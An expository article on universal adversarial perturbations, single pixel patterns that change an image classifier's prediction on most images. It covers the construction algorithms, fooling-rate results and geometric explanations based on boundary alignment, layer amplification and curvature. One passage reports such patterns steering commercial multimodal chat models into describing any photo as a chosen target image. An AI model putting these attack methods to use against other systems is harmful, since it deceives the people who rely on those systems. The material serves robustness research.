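# Why a single perturbation can make an image classifier misread most images

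## What is a universal perturbation, and what about it needs explaining?

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single small pattern of pixel changes that alters an image classifier's answer on most images it is added to. The pattern is the same for every image, and at the usual strengths people notice little or no difference. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016, published at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2017) that such patterns exist for six neural networks that were then among the best image classifiers.

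Researchers already knew that a small change to an image could make a classifier misread it. Akhtar and Mian (2018) recount in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* that Szegedy and colleagues had found this some years earlier, and that faster methods for computing such changes followed. But each change was computed for one image, so it could exploit whatever weakness the classifier had near that image. A universal perturbation has to work on photographs of a whale, a teapot and a church, which suggests that the classifier has the same weakness nearly everywhere. Researchers have looked for the source of this weakness in the geometry of the classifier's boundaries, in class features that the perturbation carries, and in the design of the networks.

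### Images as points, classes as regions

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for these networks, has three values per pixel, so 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 255. We can treat this list as a point in a space with d = 150,528 dimensions. Changing the image moves the point. A perturbation is a vector that describes such a move, and adding the same perturbation v to two images shifts both points by the same distance in the same direction.

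An image classifier turns such a point into one score per class. ImageNet, the dataset behind most of these experiments, has 1,000 classes, so a network trained on it produces 1,000 scores, called logits, and then converts them into probabilities. The predicted class, k̂(x), is the class with the highest logit. A decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the highest logit. These boundaries divide the space into regions, each with a single predicted class.

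Papers on this subject often use two measures of a perturbation's length. The ℓ2 norm is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The same pattern can seem small by one measure and large by the other. An ℓ∞ limit of 10 lets each pixel value move by at most 10 steps out of 255, but a pattern that changes all 150,528 values by 10 has an ℓ2 length of 10 × √150,528, or about 3,900.

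For every image x there is a shortest move that changes the prediction:

r(x) = the smallest r, in ℓ2 length, such that k̂(x + r) ≠ k̂(x).

The vector r(x) is the shortest perturbation that moves image x to the decision boundary. The shortest path from a point to a smooth surface meets the surface at a right angle, so r(x) points along the boundary's normal at the point it reaches.

Finding r(x) is easy when the classifier is linear. With two classes and a score f(x) = w·x + b whose sign decides the class, the boundary is flat and r(x) = −f(x) w / ‖w‖², a step along the weight vector w. With more classes, one computes the distance to the boundary with each rival class and steps across the nearest boundary. Each distance is the gap between the two classes' scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors.

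The boundaries of a deep network are curved, so *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) approximates them repeatedly with linear ones. At the current point, the algorithm replaces the network with the linear classifier that matches its scores and slopes there. It takes the step that would just reach that classifier's nearest boundary, then repeats the process from the new point until the predicted class changes. Finally, it lengthens the perturbation by 2% to make sure the point crosses the boundary. The procedure is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, but the ones it found were slightly smaller than those from the slower method of Szegedy and colleagues. On CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, two ImageNet classifiers, the average perturbation was only 0.27% and 0.19% of the image's own ℓ2 length, so the typical photograph is very close to a boundary.

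### The two conditions

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call a vector v universal for a classifier and a population of images if it meets two conditions:

1. ‖v‖ ≤ ξ: the length of v, in whichever norm one has chosen, stays within a limit ξ.
2. For an image x drawn at random from the population, k̂(x + v) ≠ k̂(x) with probability at least 1 − δ.

The probability in the second condition is the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct. A fooling rate of 90% therefore does not mean a 90-point loss of accuracy. CaffeNet, for example, misclassifies 42.6% of clean ImageNet images, so some of the changes counted in its fooling rate replace one wrong answer with another, and a few may replace a wrong answer with the right one.

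The definition is also untargeted, meaning that any change of class counts, whereas a targeted perturbation has to push images into one class chosen in advance. Universality means that a perturbation works across images. Akhtar and Mian distinguish this from transfer, which is a perturbation's success on a network other than the one it was computed for. A perturbation could in principle have either property without the other.

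### How the 2016 algorithm builds the pattern

The algorithm takes a trained network, a set X of sample images, a limit ξ and a desired fooling rate, and runs as follows.

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next image xᵢ from X and classify xᵢ + v. If the prediction already differs from the prediction for xᵢ, leave v alone and move on.
3. If the prediction has not changed, run DeepFool from the point xᵢ + v to find the smallest extra push Δvᵢ that carries it across a boundary.
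4. Add Δvᵢ to v. If the sum now exceeds the limit, replace it with the nearest vector that respects the limit.
5. After a full pass through X, measure the fooling rate on X. Stop if it has reached the target; otherwise make another pass.

For an ℓ∞ limit, the projection in step 4 clips every pixel change to the range from −ξ to ξ. For an ℓ2 limit, it shrinks the whole vector and keeps its direction. Either projection can undo part of what earlier steps achieved, and a push that helps with one image can carry another back into its original region, so the algorithm makes several passes. It looks for a universal perturbation that is small enough, not for the smallest one.

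*Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) points out that this loop is not guaranteed to converge, and replaces it with plain gradient steps. Each step takes a small batch of images, computes how their average training loss changes with v, moves v to raise that loss, and projects the result. No step has to locate the boundary of an individual image, and the method ran 13 times faster.

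### What it did to ImageNet classifiers

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their patterns from 10,000 training images, on average ten per class, and tested them on the 50,000 unseen images of the ImageNet validation set. They set the size limit ξ to 10 for the ℓ∞ norm, where the mean image norm is about 250, and to 2,000 for the ℓ2 norm, where the mean is about 50,000. Both limits are about 4% of the size of a typical image. The table gives the patterns' fooling rates on the validation images. The last column comes from *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), in which Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu added random noise within the same ℓ∞ limit to the inputs of the same six architectures.

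| Network | Universal, ℓ∞ ≤ 10 | Universal, ℓ2 ≤ 2,000 | Random noise, ℓ∞ ≤ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% | 12.9% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% | 12.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% | 10.3% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% | 8.6% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% | 8.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% | 9.0% |

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, have since surpassed these figures, reaching 93 to 98% on five classic networks with the same ℓ∞ limit of 10. They also reran the 2016 algorithm and got much lower results than the original paper, for instance 55% on GoogLeNet instead of 78.9%. Differences in implementation or in the stopping rule may account for the gap. The exact percentages from 2016 deserve some caution, but the phenomenon has only become stronger with better optimisation.

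Universal perturbations also work on newer models. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed one pattern with an ℓ∞ limit of 12 and tested it on nine CLIP encoders, networks that match images with text, none of which had been used to compute it. On average it removed 63% of their ImageNet accuracy. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) attacked commercial chat models without access to their internals, using patterns with a limit of 16. Each pattern was designed to make the model describe any photograph as if it were one chosen target image. On photographs not used to build the pattern, this succeeded in 61.7% of cases with GPT-4o, 56.7% with Gemini 2.0 and 15.9% with Claude. The test for success was lenient, a similarity score above 0.3 between the two captions, and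 on GPT-4o only 9.9% of the captions matched all three keywords of the target.

### What an explanation has to account for

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. This comparison needs more care than the table suggests, because noise spread evenly between −10 and 10 has an ℓ2 length of only about 2,200, while an optimised pattern can sit at the limit everywhere and reach 3,900. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also compared the two at equal ℓ2 length on CaffeNet. At length 2,000, their universal pattern fooled 85% of the validation images, while random vectors fooled 10%. The sum of the per-image perturbations over X and a perturbation computed for one randomly picked image also did far worse than the universal pattern at comparable length.

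Random noise is weak because a random direction in d dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. A random vector of length L typically has a component of only about L/√d along that fixed direction, so noise needs a length of roughly √d × ‖r(x)‖ to cross a boundary at distance ‖r(x)‖. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derives this scaling for linear classifiers with random weights and finds that it also accurately predicts the behaviour of deep image classifiers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put the required length at about 20,000 for most ImageNet images. They argue that the best universal perturbation would need to be about that long too if the boundaries near different images had unrelated orientations, but the one they found is ten times shorter.

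The success on unseen images sharpens the point. Between the images used to build a pattern and the validation images, the fooling rate never fell by more than 2.4 percentage points on any of the six networks. With only 500 images in X, an average of one for every two classes, the GoogLeNet pattern still fooled more than 30% of the validation set. (Zhang and colleagues got just 16% when they repeated this with the 2016 algorithm, but 88% with their own method and the same number of images.)

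The pattern's success on 50,000 new images needs explaining more than its high fooling rates do, because one pattern could fool a few hundred given images even if their boundaries shared no structure. Suppose that the boundary normals of different images were unrelated, and so nearly perpendicular to one another. Adding up the shortest pushes for N chosen images could still fool all of them at once, because perpendicular pushes do not cancel. By Pythagoras, the sum of N pushes of length r has length √N × r. The estimate of 20,000 for random noise implies an r of about 50, while DeepFool's averages imply something nearer 100 or 135. With r in that range, an ℓ2 limit of 2,000 would be enough to fool between about 200 and 1,600 images. But the resulting pattern would affect any other image no more than random noise does, and fooling all 10,000 images in X this way would need a length of at least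 5,000.

A network can have more than one universal perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled X into five different orders and obtained five different perturbations for GoogLeNet. The normalised inner product of any two, which runs from 0 for perpendicular vectors to 1 for parallel ones, never exceeded 0.1, so they were at least 84 degrees apart. An explanation therefore can't rely on a single bad direction in the space of images. But two random vectors in this space would typically have an inner product of around 0.003, so the perturbations could still overlap much more than they would by chance. The five patterns look similar in texture.

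Patterns also transfer partially to other networks. For each ℓ∞ pattern from the 2016 paper, the next table gives the fooling rate on the network it was computed for, then the highest and lowest rates among the other five.

| Pattern computed on | Same network | Highest on another network | Lowest on another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 74.0% (VGG-F) | 39.9% (VGG-16 and VGG-19) |
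| VGG-F | 93.7% | 71.8% (CaffeNet) | 42.1% (VGG-16 and VGG-19) |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 46.2% (VGG-F) | 39.2% (VGG-16) |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.1% (VGG-19) | 55.8% (CaffeNet) |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 73.5% (VGG-16) | 53.6% (GoogLeNet) |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 50.5% (GoogLeNet) | 45.5% (VGG-19) |

The pattern computed for VGG-19 fools every other network tested on more than 53% of images. The weakest transfer in the table is from GoogLeNet to VGG-16, at 39.2%, which is still more than four times the rate for random noise on VGG-16. Transfer in the opposite direction is stronger, with the VGG-16 pattern fooling GoogLeNet on 56.5% of images. Patterns transfer best between similar networks. VGG-16 and VGG-19 differ mainly in depth, and each one's pattern has a fooling rate only about five percentage points lower on the other than on its own network. The patterns therefore depend partly on something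 that networks of quite different design have in common and partly on something specific to each network. All six networks were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, so the common part could come from the data as easily as from anything the architectures share.

Finally, the classifier assigns most of the fooled images to a few dominant classes out of the 1,000, although the algorithm requires only that the prediction change and does not specify the new class.

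## Is it enough that the shortest routes to the boundary line up across images?

Researchers first explained universal perturbations by proposing that the shortest routes to the boundary run in similar directions for different images. A perturbation that works well for one image would then work fairly well for many. Experiments partly support this. The boundary normals of different images overlap far more than they would by chance, and a random pattern drawn from their shared directions fools the classifier on nearly four times as many images as ordinary noise does. But an optimised pattern of the same length fools it on more than twice as many as that, and the theory of flat boundaries does not explain how such a short pattern can do so.

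Suppose the boundary near an image x is flat, and let r(x) be the shortest vector from x to the boundary. A perturbation v then changes the prediction if it moves x far enough in the direction of r(x), which means r(x)·v ≥ ‖r(x)‖². If these directions are unrelated across images, a fixed v does little better than random noise, whose typical component along each direction is about ‖v‖/√d, where d is the number of input dimensions. But if the directions all lie in a shared subspace of m dimensions, v can lie there too, and its typical component along each is about ‖v‖/√m. A universal perturbation could then be shorter than random noise with the same effect by a factor of about √(d/m).

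### How much the normals overlap

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this on CaffeNet in their 2016 paper. They computed r(x) for a set of validation images, scaled each vector to length 1 and made these vectors the columns of a matrix. The matrix's singular value decomposition finds the direction that captures as much as possible of the columns' total squared length, then the best direction perpendicular to that one, and so on. Each direction's singular value measures how much it captures. The singular values decline slowly for random columns but fell quickly for the boundary normals, so a small number of directions captures a large share of the normals' total squared length.

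Adding a random vector of length 2,000 from the subspace of the first 100 directions made the classifier misread nearly 38% of images not used in the decomposition. A random vector from the whole space fooled it on 10%, and the optimised pattern on 85%.

A rough calculation suggests that flat boundaries can account for the 38%. A random vector of length 2,000 in a 100-dimensional subspace has a component of about 200 along any given direction in it, with either sign equally likely. If every image were at the typical distance from the boundary, 50 to 135 by the earlier estimates, and every normal lay entirely in the subspace, between 25% and 40% of the images would cross. The agreement is loose, because by the same calculation ordinary noise should fool the classifier on almost no images, but it does so on 10%. Some images are probably much closer to a boundary than is typical.

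The calculation also implies that a random vector in the subspace pushes at most half the images towards their nearest boundary on average, because the sign is equally likely to be positive or negative for each image. The optimised pattern must either push most images towards their nearest boundary or push many across other boundaries. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the gap between 38% with a random direction and 85% with the optimised pattern to the algorithm's choice of a specific direction.

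Instead of drawing a direction at random, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) used the single best one. In *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, they computed per-image perturbations for 64 images, scaled them to length 1 and took their top singular vector as a universal perturbation. This worked with three different per-image attacks, including DeepFool. On ImageNet networks, the fooling rates were comparable to those of the 2016 algorithm when it was given the same 64 images, but that algorithm does badly with so few.

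Their theorem shows how much overlap such a shortcut needs. Let λ be the share of the per-image directions' total squared length that the top direction captures, and let s be the length of the longest per-image perturbation. For any cutoff c below √λ, a step of length s/c along the top direction, with the right sign for each image, fools a share of images at most (1 − λ)/(1 − c²) lower than the per-image attack does. If more images than that had a component below c along the top direction, the average squared component could not be as high as λ. With λ = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the universal perturbation is twice as long as the longest per-image one and its fooling rate is at most about 13 percentage points lower. With λ = 0.1 the guarantee is nearly useless, because the guaranteed fooling rate can never exceed λ. Kamath and colleagues found a steep drop in singular values for a ResNet18 trained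 on CIFAR-10 (a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes), but a steep drop does not by itself mean that λ is close to 1.

A second theorem in the same paper helps explain why so few images are enough. If the top direction stands out clearly from the next one, the number of images needed to find it grows with 1/λ and the logarithm of d, rather than d itself.

### The flat-boundary theorem

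In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) prove a theorem for flat boundaries. They measure lengths in units of the distance to the boundary, so ‖r(x)‖ = 1 for every image, and make two assumptions.

1. The normals nearly fit into a subspace S of m dimensions. For almost every image, the part of r(x) that lies in S has a length of at least 1 − ξ. In this theorem ξ is the misalignment of the normals, and has nothing to do with the size limit ξ in the definition of a universal perturbation.
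2. The boundary behaves as if it were flat out to a distance ρ. Whenever ‖v‖ ≤ ρ and |r(x)·v| ≥ 1, adding either v or −v to x changes the prediction.

If both conditions hold for ρ = √(em) / (δ(1 − ξ)), where e ≈ 2.718, there is a vector v of length at most ρ such that, for at least a fraction 1 − δ of images, adding v or −v changes the prediction.

In the proof, v is a random point on the sphere of radius ρ in S. For any fixed direction in S, a random unit vector has a component of absolute value at least δ/√(em) along it with probability at least 1 − δ. Multiplying this lower bound by ρ and by 1 − ξ gives exactly 1, the distance to the boundary. So for each image, v or −v crosses the boundary with probability at least 1 − δ. A random v therefore succeeds, on average, on at least a fraction 1 − δ of all images, so some v must succeed on at least that fraction.

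In the simplest case, a linear classifier, each boundary normal is the difference between two classes' weight vectors. With L classes, these differences span L − 1 dimensions, so the misalignment ξ is zero and m = L − 1. The table gives the length given by the theorem for δ = 0.1 and 224 by 224 pixel colour images, in units of the distance to the boundary. The last row applies the same formula to normals that span the whole space.

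| Case | m | √m | Length ρ in the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, 10 classes | 9 | 3 | 49 |
| Linear classifier, 1,000 classes | 999 | 32 | 521 |
| No shared subspace | 150,528 | 388 | 6,397 |

For 1,000 classes, the theorem gives a length of 521, about a twelfth of the 6,397 needed for random noise when both include the constant √e/δ ≈ 16.5. The usual figure for random noise, √d ≈ 388, is smaller than 521 only because it omits this constant. The constant is also larger than necessary. Approximating the component with a normal distribution gives a length of about 8√m for a 90% success rate, half of what the theorem requires. The theorem is therefore useful for showing how the length scales with √m, but its absolute lengths are poor predictions.

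The constants still matter because the second assumption has to hold out to a distance of ρ from the image. With 1,000 classes and a boundary 50 units away, ρ is about 26,000, which is more than half the norm of a typical ImageNet photograph and well beyond what most people would call the neighbourhood of an image. Tsuzuku (2019), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, says that universal perturbations have been proven to exist only under "strong geometrical assumptions" about the boundaries.

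Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues themselves regard the flat account as incomplete, for a different reason. The normals to a deep network's decision boundary approximately span a subspace, but its dimension is typically larger than the number of classes, so the theorem allows universal perturbations much longer than the real ones. CaffeNet's pattern fooled 85% of images at a length 15 to 40 times the typical distance to the boundary. A random vector from the normals' subspace could do as well at that length only if the subspace had no more than about 60 dimensions, even when the vector may use either sign.

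This objection falls short of a refutation. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest universal perturbation, so a short one may exist even if the limit is high. An optimised vector can also be much better than a random one from the same subspace. An experiment on CIFAR-10 with LeNet, a small network, provides stronger evidence. It compared random vectors from the subspace of normals with random vectors from a subspace chosen for the curvature of the boundary, all at one fifth of the length that random noise needs to fool the network on most images. Vectors from the curvature subspace gave fooling rates of nearly 85%, higher than those from the subspace of normals.

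Recent measurements around single images also count against purely flat boundaries. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images for the shortest step across a boundary, then for the shortest such step perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 mutually perpendicular steps. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, and for normally trained networks the perturbations became noticeable only beyond the fiftieth step. A linear classifier with ten classes would have only nine such steps, because the normals to its boundaries span nine dimensions and a step perpendicular to all of them never reaches a boundary.

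Each of these subspaces belongs to one image, and Paiton and colleagues did not test whether different images share them. Their result suggests that comparing only each image's shortest route could understate the overlap, because an image with dozens of short routes has many more chances of being vulnerable to a direction that also works on other images.

### From a direction to a single vector

The theorem gives a direction whose sign can be chosen separately for each image, but a universal perturbation adds the same vector to every image. If a linear classifier has two equally common classes, a vector that pushes class A across the boundary pushes class B further away from it, so a single vector fools at most half the images. Choosing the sign for each image can fool all of them.

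*Universal Adversarial Directions* (Choi and Farnia, 2022) compares adding the same vector to every image with adding the same direction scaled separately for each image, for a general classifier. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the training loss at image i, the direction in which a small step raises the loss fastest. To first order, adding v to every image raises the average loss by the average of v·gᵢ, so the best vector of a given length points along the mean gradient. If the images share only the direction v, and each has its own multiplier τᵢ with a penalty on τᵢ² to keep it small, the best multiplier for image i is proportional to v·gᵢ and the gain is proportional to (v·gᵢ)². The direction that maximises the sum of these squares is the top principal component of the gradients, the same kind of object as a top singular vector.

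If half the images had gradient g and the other half −g, the mean would be zero and no single vector would work for both halves, even though all the gradients would lie along one line. A fast drop in singular values cannot rule this out, because flipping a gradient's sign does not change the singular values. Fooling rates are needed to show that real gradients do not cancel this way. Choi and Farnia found that their directions, applied as ordinary fixed perturbations, performed about as well as universal perturbations from gradient ascent, and sometimes better.

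Having many classes probably makes it easier for one perturbation to fool most images. In a linear classifier, adding v to any image changes the logit of class k by the same amount, wₖ·v, where wₖ is the weight vector of that class. If v is long enough, every image is assigned to the class whose logit increases most, and only images already in that class keep their prediction. With balanced classes, those images make up half the total if there are two classes and one in a thousand if there are 1,000. A single vector can therefore fool nearly every image even when the boundaries are flat. However, it must move images into one particular class, which is usually further away than the nearest boundary, and the flat-boundary theorem does not give the length required.

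### Directions that the network amplifies

Researchers can also look for shared directions without using the boundary. The early layers of a network turn the image into a list of intermediate values, and a perturbation that greatly changes those values for most images will probably change many predictions too. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) used this idea to construct universal perturbations in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*.

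Write fᵢ(x) for the output of hidden layer i. Its Jacobian Jᵢ(x) is the matrix of slopes of every output value with respect to every pixel value, so for a small v

fᵢ(x + v) − fᵢ(x) ≈ Jᵢ(x)v.

Khrulkov and Oseledets stacked the Jacobians of 64 images into one matrix and searched for the pattern v that this matrix amplifies most. They measured the size of v by its largest pixel change and the size of the output by a norm that gives extra weight to the values that change most. The resulting v is a generalised singular vector. For one layer of VGG-19, the full matrix would take roughly 30 terabytes, so they used an iterative method that only needs the product of the matrix with a given vector.

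At an ℓ∞ limit of 10, the best layer of VGG-19 gave a fooling rate of 60% on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and adjusting the output norm raised this to about 63%. The best rates for VGG-16 and ResNet50 were 52% and 44%. With only 16 images, the VGG-19 pattern reached 56%. In the same authors' tests, the 2016 algorithm reached about 20% with 128 images.

The chain rule connects these results to the boundary normals. The normal between two classes points along the gradient of the difference between their logits. That gradient equals Jᵢ(x)ᵀh, where h is the gradient of the same difference with respect to the values in layer i. If the early layers strongly amplify one input direction for every image, most normals tend to have a large component along it, whichever two classes are involved. The overlap among the normals could then come from the early layers, before the network has separated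 the classes. Consistent with this, layers near the input produced better perturbations than layers near the output.

Amplification doesn't fully explain the fooling rate either. In VGG-19, the most successful layer's pattern fooled 60% of images. A later layer amplified its own best pattern almost four times as strongly, but that pattern fooled only 52%. The calculation also doesn't determine the pattern's sign, because v and −v disturb the layer equally. If each image had one flat boundary on one side, it would be hard to explain why a pattern with an arbitrary sign fools 60% of images. The VGG-19 pattern fooled ResNet50 slightly more often than ResNet50's own pattern did (47% against 44%), so networks with different boundaries share some of the sensitivity.

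The method is weaker on many newer networks. Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, repeated it with 256 images, the same ℓ∞ limit and a search for the best layer of each network. Fooling rates ranged from 13% on EfficientNetB3 to 50% on ResNet101, with 26% on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Other methods find stronger universal perturbations, so the newer networks are not necessarily safe, and the most amplified direction in a hidden layer can be a poor guide to the most damaging one.

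### Alignment and margin

Even if the normals are perfectly aligned, a small perturbation cannot push images across the boundary when they are far from it. In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) derive a bound that includes both alignment and distance. They consider a two-class classifier with a score f(x) and ask how many positive-scoring images a perturbation can push to a negative score.

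The margin of such an image is m(x) = f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖, its score divided by the steepness of the score. This is the distance to the boundary that one would estimate by treating f as linear. Next, take a subspace V of perturbations and project the gradient direction at each image onto it. Suppose the projection has a length of at least α for all but a share δ of the images, and the gradient itself is reasonably strong for all but a share γ. Then, if the gradient does not change too abruptly, perturbations in V of length up to ε have a fooling rate of roughly at least

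P(m(x) ≤ ᾱε) − δ − γ.

The factor ᾱ depends on the alignment α and on how smoothly the gradient varies. In one version of the theorem, valid for small enough ε, it is α/2. If α = 0.5 and ε = 8, the bound is then the share of images with a margin of at most 2, minus the two shares of exceptions. Halving the alignment has the same effect on the first term as doubling every margin. One can find a well-aligned subspace by taking the top singular vectors of the gradient directions, which helps justify the earlier experiments with singular vectors.

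Dohmatob and colleagues checked the bound on simulated data and on a LeNet that tells handwritten zeros from eights. One direction captured far more of the gradients than any other, the fooling rate rose quickly with ε, and the measured rates stayed above the bound. This is an easy case for the alignment account because two classes have only one boundary between them, and all the attacked images start on the same side of it, so they need to be pushed the same way. By contrast, a 1,000-class network has almost half a million pairs of classes.

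The bound also uses a weaker condition than fooling images with a universal perturbation, which must be the same vector for every image. An image counts as fooled if at least one vector in V of length up to ε changes its prediction, so different images can have different vectors. Even when V is a single line, these vectors can differ in sign and length.

### Why random perturbations would work if images filled their regions

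A theorem in the same paper requires no alignment. Suppose the region of one class is compact (closed and bounded) and the images in it are uniformly distributed over its volume. Then some universal perturbations about √d times shorter than a typical image push nearly all of these images out of the region, and one can pick them at random without knowing anything about the classifier.

The proof begins with a ball of radius 1. If the ball is shifted by a distance ε in any direction, it overlaps its original position in a lens that fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − ε²/4). The volume of a ball in d dimensions scales with the d-th power of its radius, so the overlap is at most a share (1 − ε²/4)^(d/2) ≤ e^(−dε²/8) of the whole. With d in the thousands, even a tiny shift leaves almost no overlap, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. The classical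 Riesz–Sobolev rearrangement inequality extends this to other shapes because, among regions of equal volume, the ball has the largest average overlap with its original position when shifted in a random direction. For a region with the volume of a ball of radius R, the theorem replaces ε by ε/(2R).

ImageNet classifiers do not behave like this. If R is about 50,000, the length of a typical photograph, the theorem implies that random noise of length 2,000 fools a classifier on more than 99.9% of images. It fools CaffeNet on 10%. The theorem fails here because its assumptions do not hold. A classifier's regions need not be bounded, and a linear classifier's never are. More importantly, natural images are not spread evenly over a region. Nearly all points in the space of images look like static, and photographs are a tiny fraction of it. Dohmatob and colleagues conjecture that the theorem still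 holds if the data only have some minimum density everywhere in the region, but photographs do not meet that condition either. They are close to the boundary in a few special directions and far from it in almost all others.

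## Does the curvature of the decision boundary explain it?

If the decision boundary bends around an image, a perturbation can push the image out of its class region without heading for the nearest boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that universal perturbations work this way. They propose that the boundary bends around most images in the same few directions, so a step in one of those directions takes most images across it. Experiments on small networks support the existence of such directions. It is less certain that the bending causes the vulnerability, because a slight tilt shared by most images' boundaries would have a similar effect.

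### A sideways step out of a disk

Consider the plane that contains an image x, its shortest perturbation r(x) and another direction v at a right angle to r(x). Choose the unit of length so that the boundary is at distance 1. Suppose that the part of the class region in this plane lies inside a disk of radius R, whose edge touches the boundary at the point nearest to x. The image is then at distance R − 1 from the centre of the disk. By Pythagoras, a sideways step of length s along v takes it to a distance of √((R − 1)² + s²) from the centre. It reaches the edge of the disk when this distance equals R, which happens at

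s = √(R² − (R − 1)²) = √(2R − 1).

The sideways step needed to reach the edge is 3 for R = 5 and about 10 for R = 50. As the disk grows, its edge approaches a straight line, which a sideways step never reaches. If the boundary bends away from the image (negative curvature), a sideways step increases the distance to it.

The step grows only with the square root of R, so a gentle bend is enough. CaffeNet's universal perturbation fooled 85% of images at a length of 2,000, while the boundary is typically between 50 and 135 away from an image. A sideways step of 2,000 is enough to leave a disk with a radius of about 40,000 if the boundary is 50 away, or about 15,000 if it is 135 away. For comparison, a typical ImageNet photograph has a length of about 50,000, which is its distance from a completely black image.

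The flat-boundary theorem requires choosing between v and −v separately for each image. A curved boundary removes this requirement because a sideways step exits a disk in either direction, so a single vector can work for nearly every image. This would also explain how the patterns of Khrulkov and Oseledets could fool VGG-19 on 60% of images even though their method did not determine the sign.

If the boundary curved around images like this in every direction, random noise would fool the classifier too. In a d-dimensional ball of radius R, a typical point is only about R/d from the surface, and by the same calculation a sideways step of about R√(2/d) reaches it. The theorem of Dohmatob and colleagues about images that fill their region covers this case, where a step in almost any direction works. Real classifiers withstand random noise, so curvature can explain the effect only if the boundary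 curves this way in a small set of directions that many images share.

### The curvature theorem

This theorem and the flat-boundary theorem come from the same 2017 paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference as *Robustness of Classifiers to Universal Perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018). Let z = x + r(x) be the boundary point nearest to x, and let F be the rival class's logit minus the original class's, so that F is positive beyond the boundary. Let H be the Hessian of F at z, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the slope of F changes from point to point. As before, the unit of length is the distance to the boundary, so ‖r‖ = 1. The theorem makes two assumptions.

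1. Out to a distance ρ from almost every image, a quadratic approximation of the boundary is good enough to guarantee success. Any v of length up to ρ changes the prediction if (v − r)ᵀH(v − r) + α r·(v − r) ≥ 0, where α is the length of F's gradient at z.
2. There is a subspace S of m dimensions in which the boundary bends around almost every image in most directions. For a random unit vector v in S, with probability at least 1 − β, every vector u in the plane of r and v satisfies uᵀHu / α ≥ κ‖u‖², for some κ > 0.

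Without the Hessian term, the first condition reduces to r·v ≥ 1, the condition for crossing a flat boundary. (The paper prints the inequality with the opposite sign, but its proof uses the version given here.) Under these assumptions there is a single vector v that changes the prediction on at least a fraction 1 − δ − β of images and has a length of at most

ρ = √(2 log(2/δ)/m) · κ⁻¹ + κ^(−1/2).

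Together, the two assumptions guarantee success whenever κ‖v − r‖² + r·(v − r) ≥ 0. In the plane of r and v, this inequality holds everywhere outside the disk of radius R = 1/(2κ) that touches the boundary at z. The second term of the bound is therefore √(2R), almost exactly the length of the sideways step. The first term allows for vectors that are not perfectly sideways.

The proof draws v at random from the sphere of radius ρ in S. Multiplying out the inequality gives

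κρ² + κ − 1 + (1 − 2κ) r·v ≥ 0.

The term κρ² is the gain from moving sideways past a bent boundary. The term with r·v is negative if v points away from the nearest boundary point, but a random vector in m dimensions rarely has a large component along any fixed direction. The probability that r·v falls below −ρ√(2 log(2/δ)/m) is at most δ, and the length ρ in the theorem is large enough for the gain to offset a loss of that size. A random v therefore fools each image with probability at least 1 − δ − β, so, as in the flat case, some particular v must fool at least that fraction of all images.

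With δ = 0.1 and m = 100, the bound is 5.6 for R = 5 and about 34 for R = 50. Increasing m to 1,000 lowers the bound for R = 50 to about 18. In the flat case, the guaranteed length instead grows with √m because v needs a component along each image's normal. With a bent boundary that component is unhelpful, so adding dimensions lowers the bound, as long as the boundary still bends around the images in most of those dimensions.

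### Finding the shared directions

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for such a subspace in LeNet, using 100 training images from CIFAR-10. They computed the Hessian at the boundary point nearest to each image and projected out the normal direction, which leaves only the curvature of the boundary. They then averaged the 100 matrices and took the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If the boundary bends around some images and away from others along a given direction, those curvatures largely cancel in the average, so the leading eigenvectors are directions along which the boundary bends around many images.

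They checked the result on 1,000 validation images. When the subspace was small, the boundary near these unseen images had clearly positive curvature on average across random directions in the subspace.

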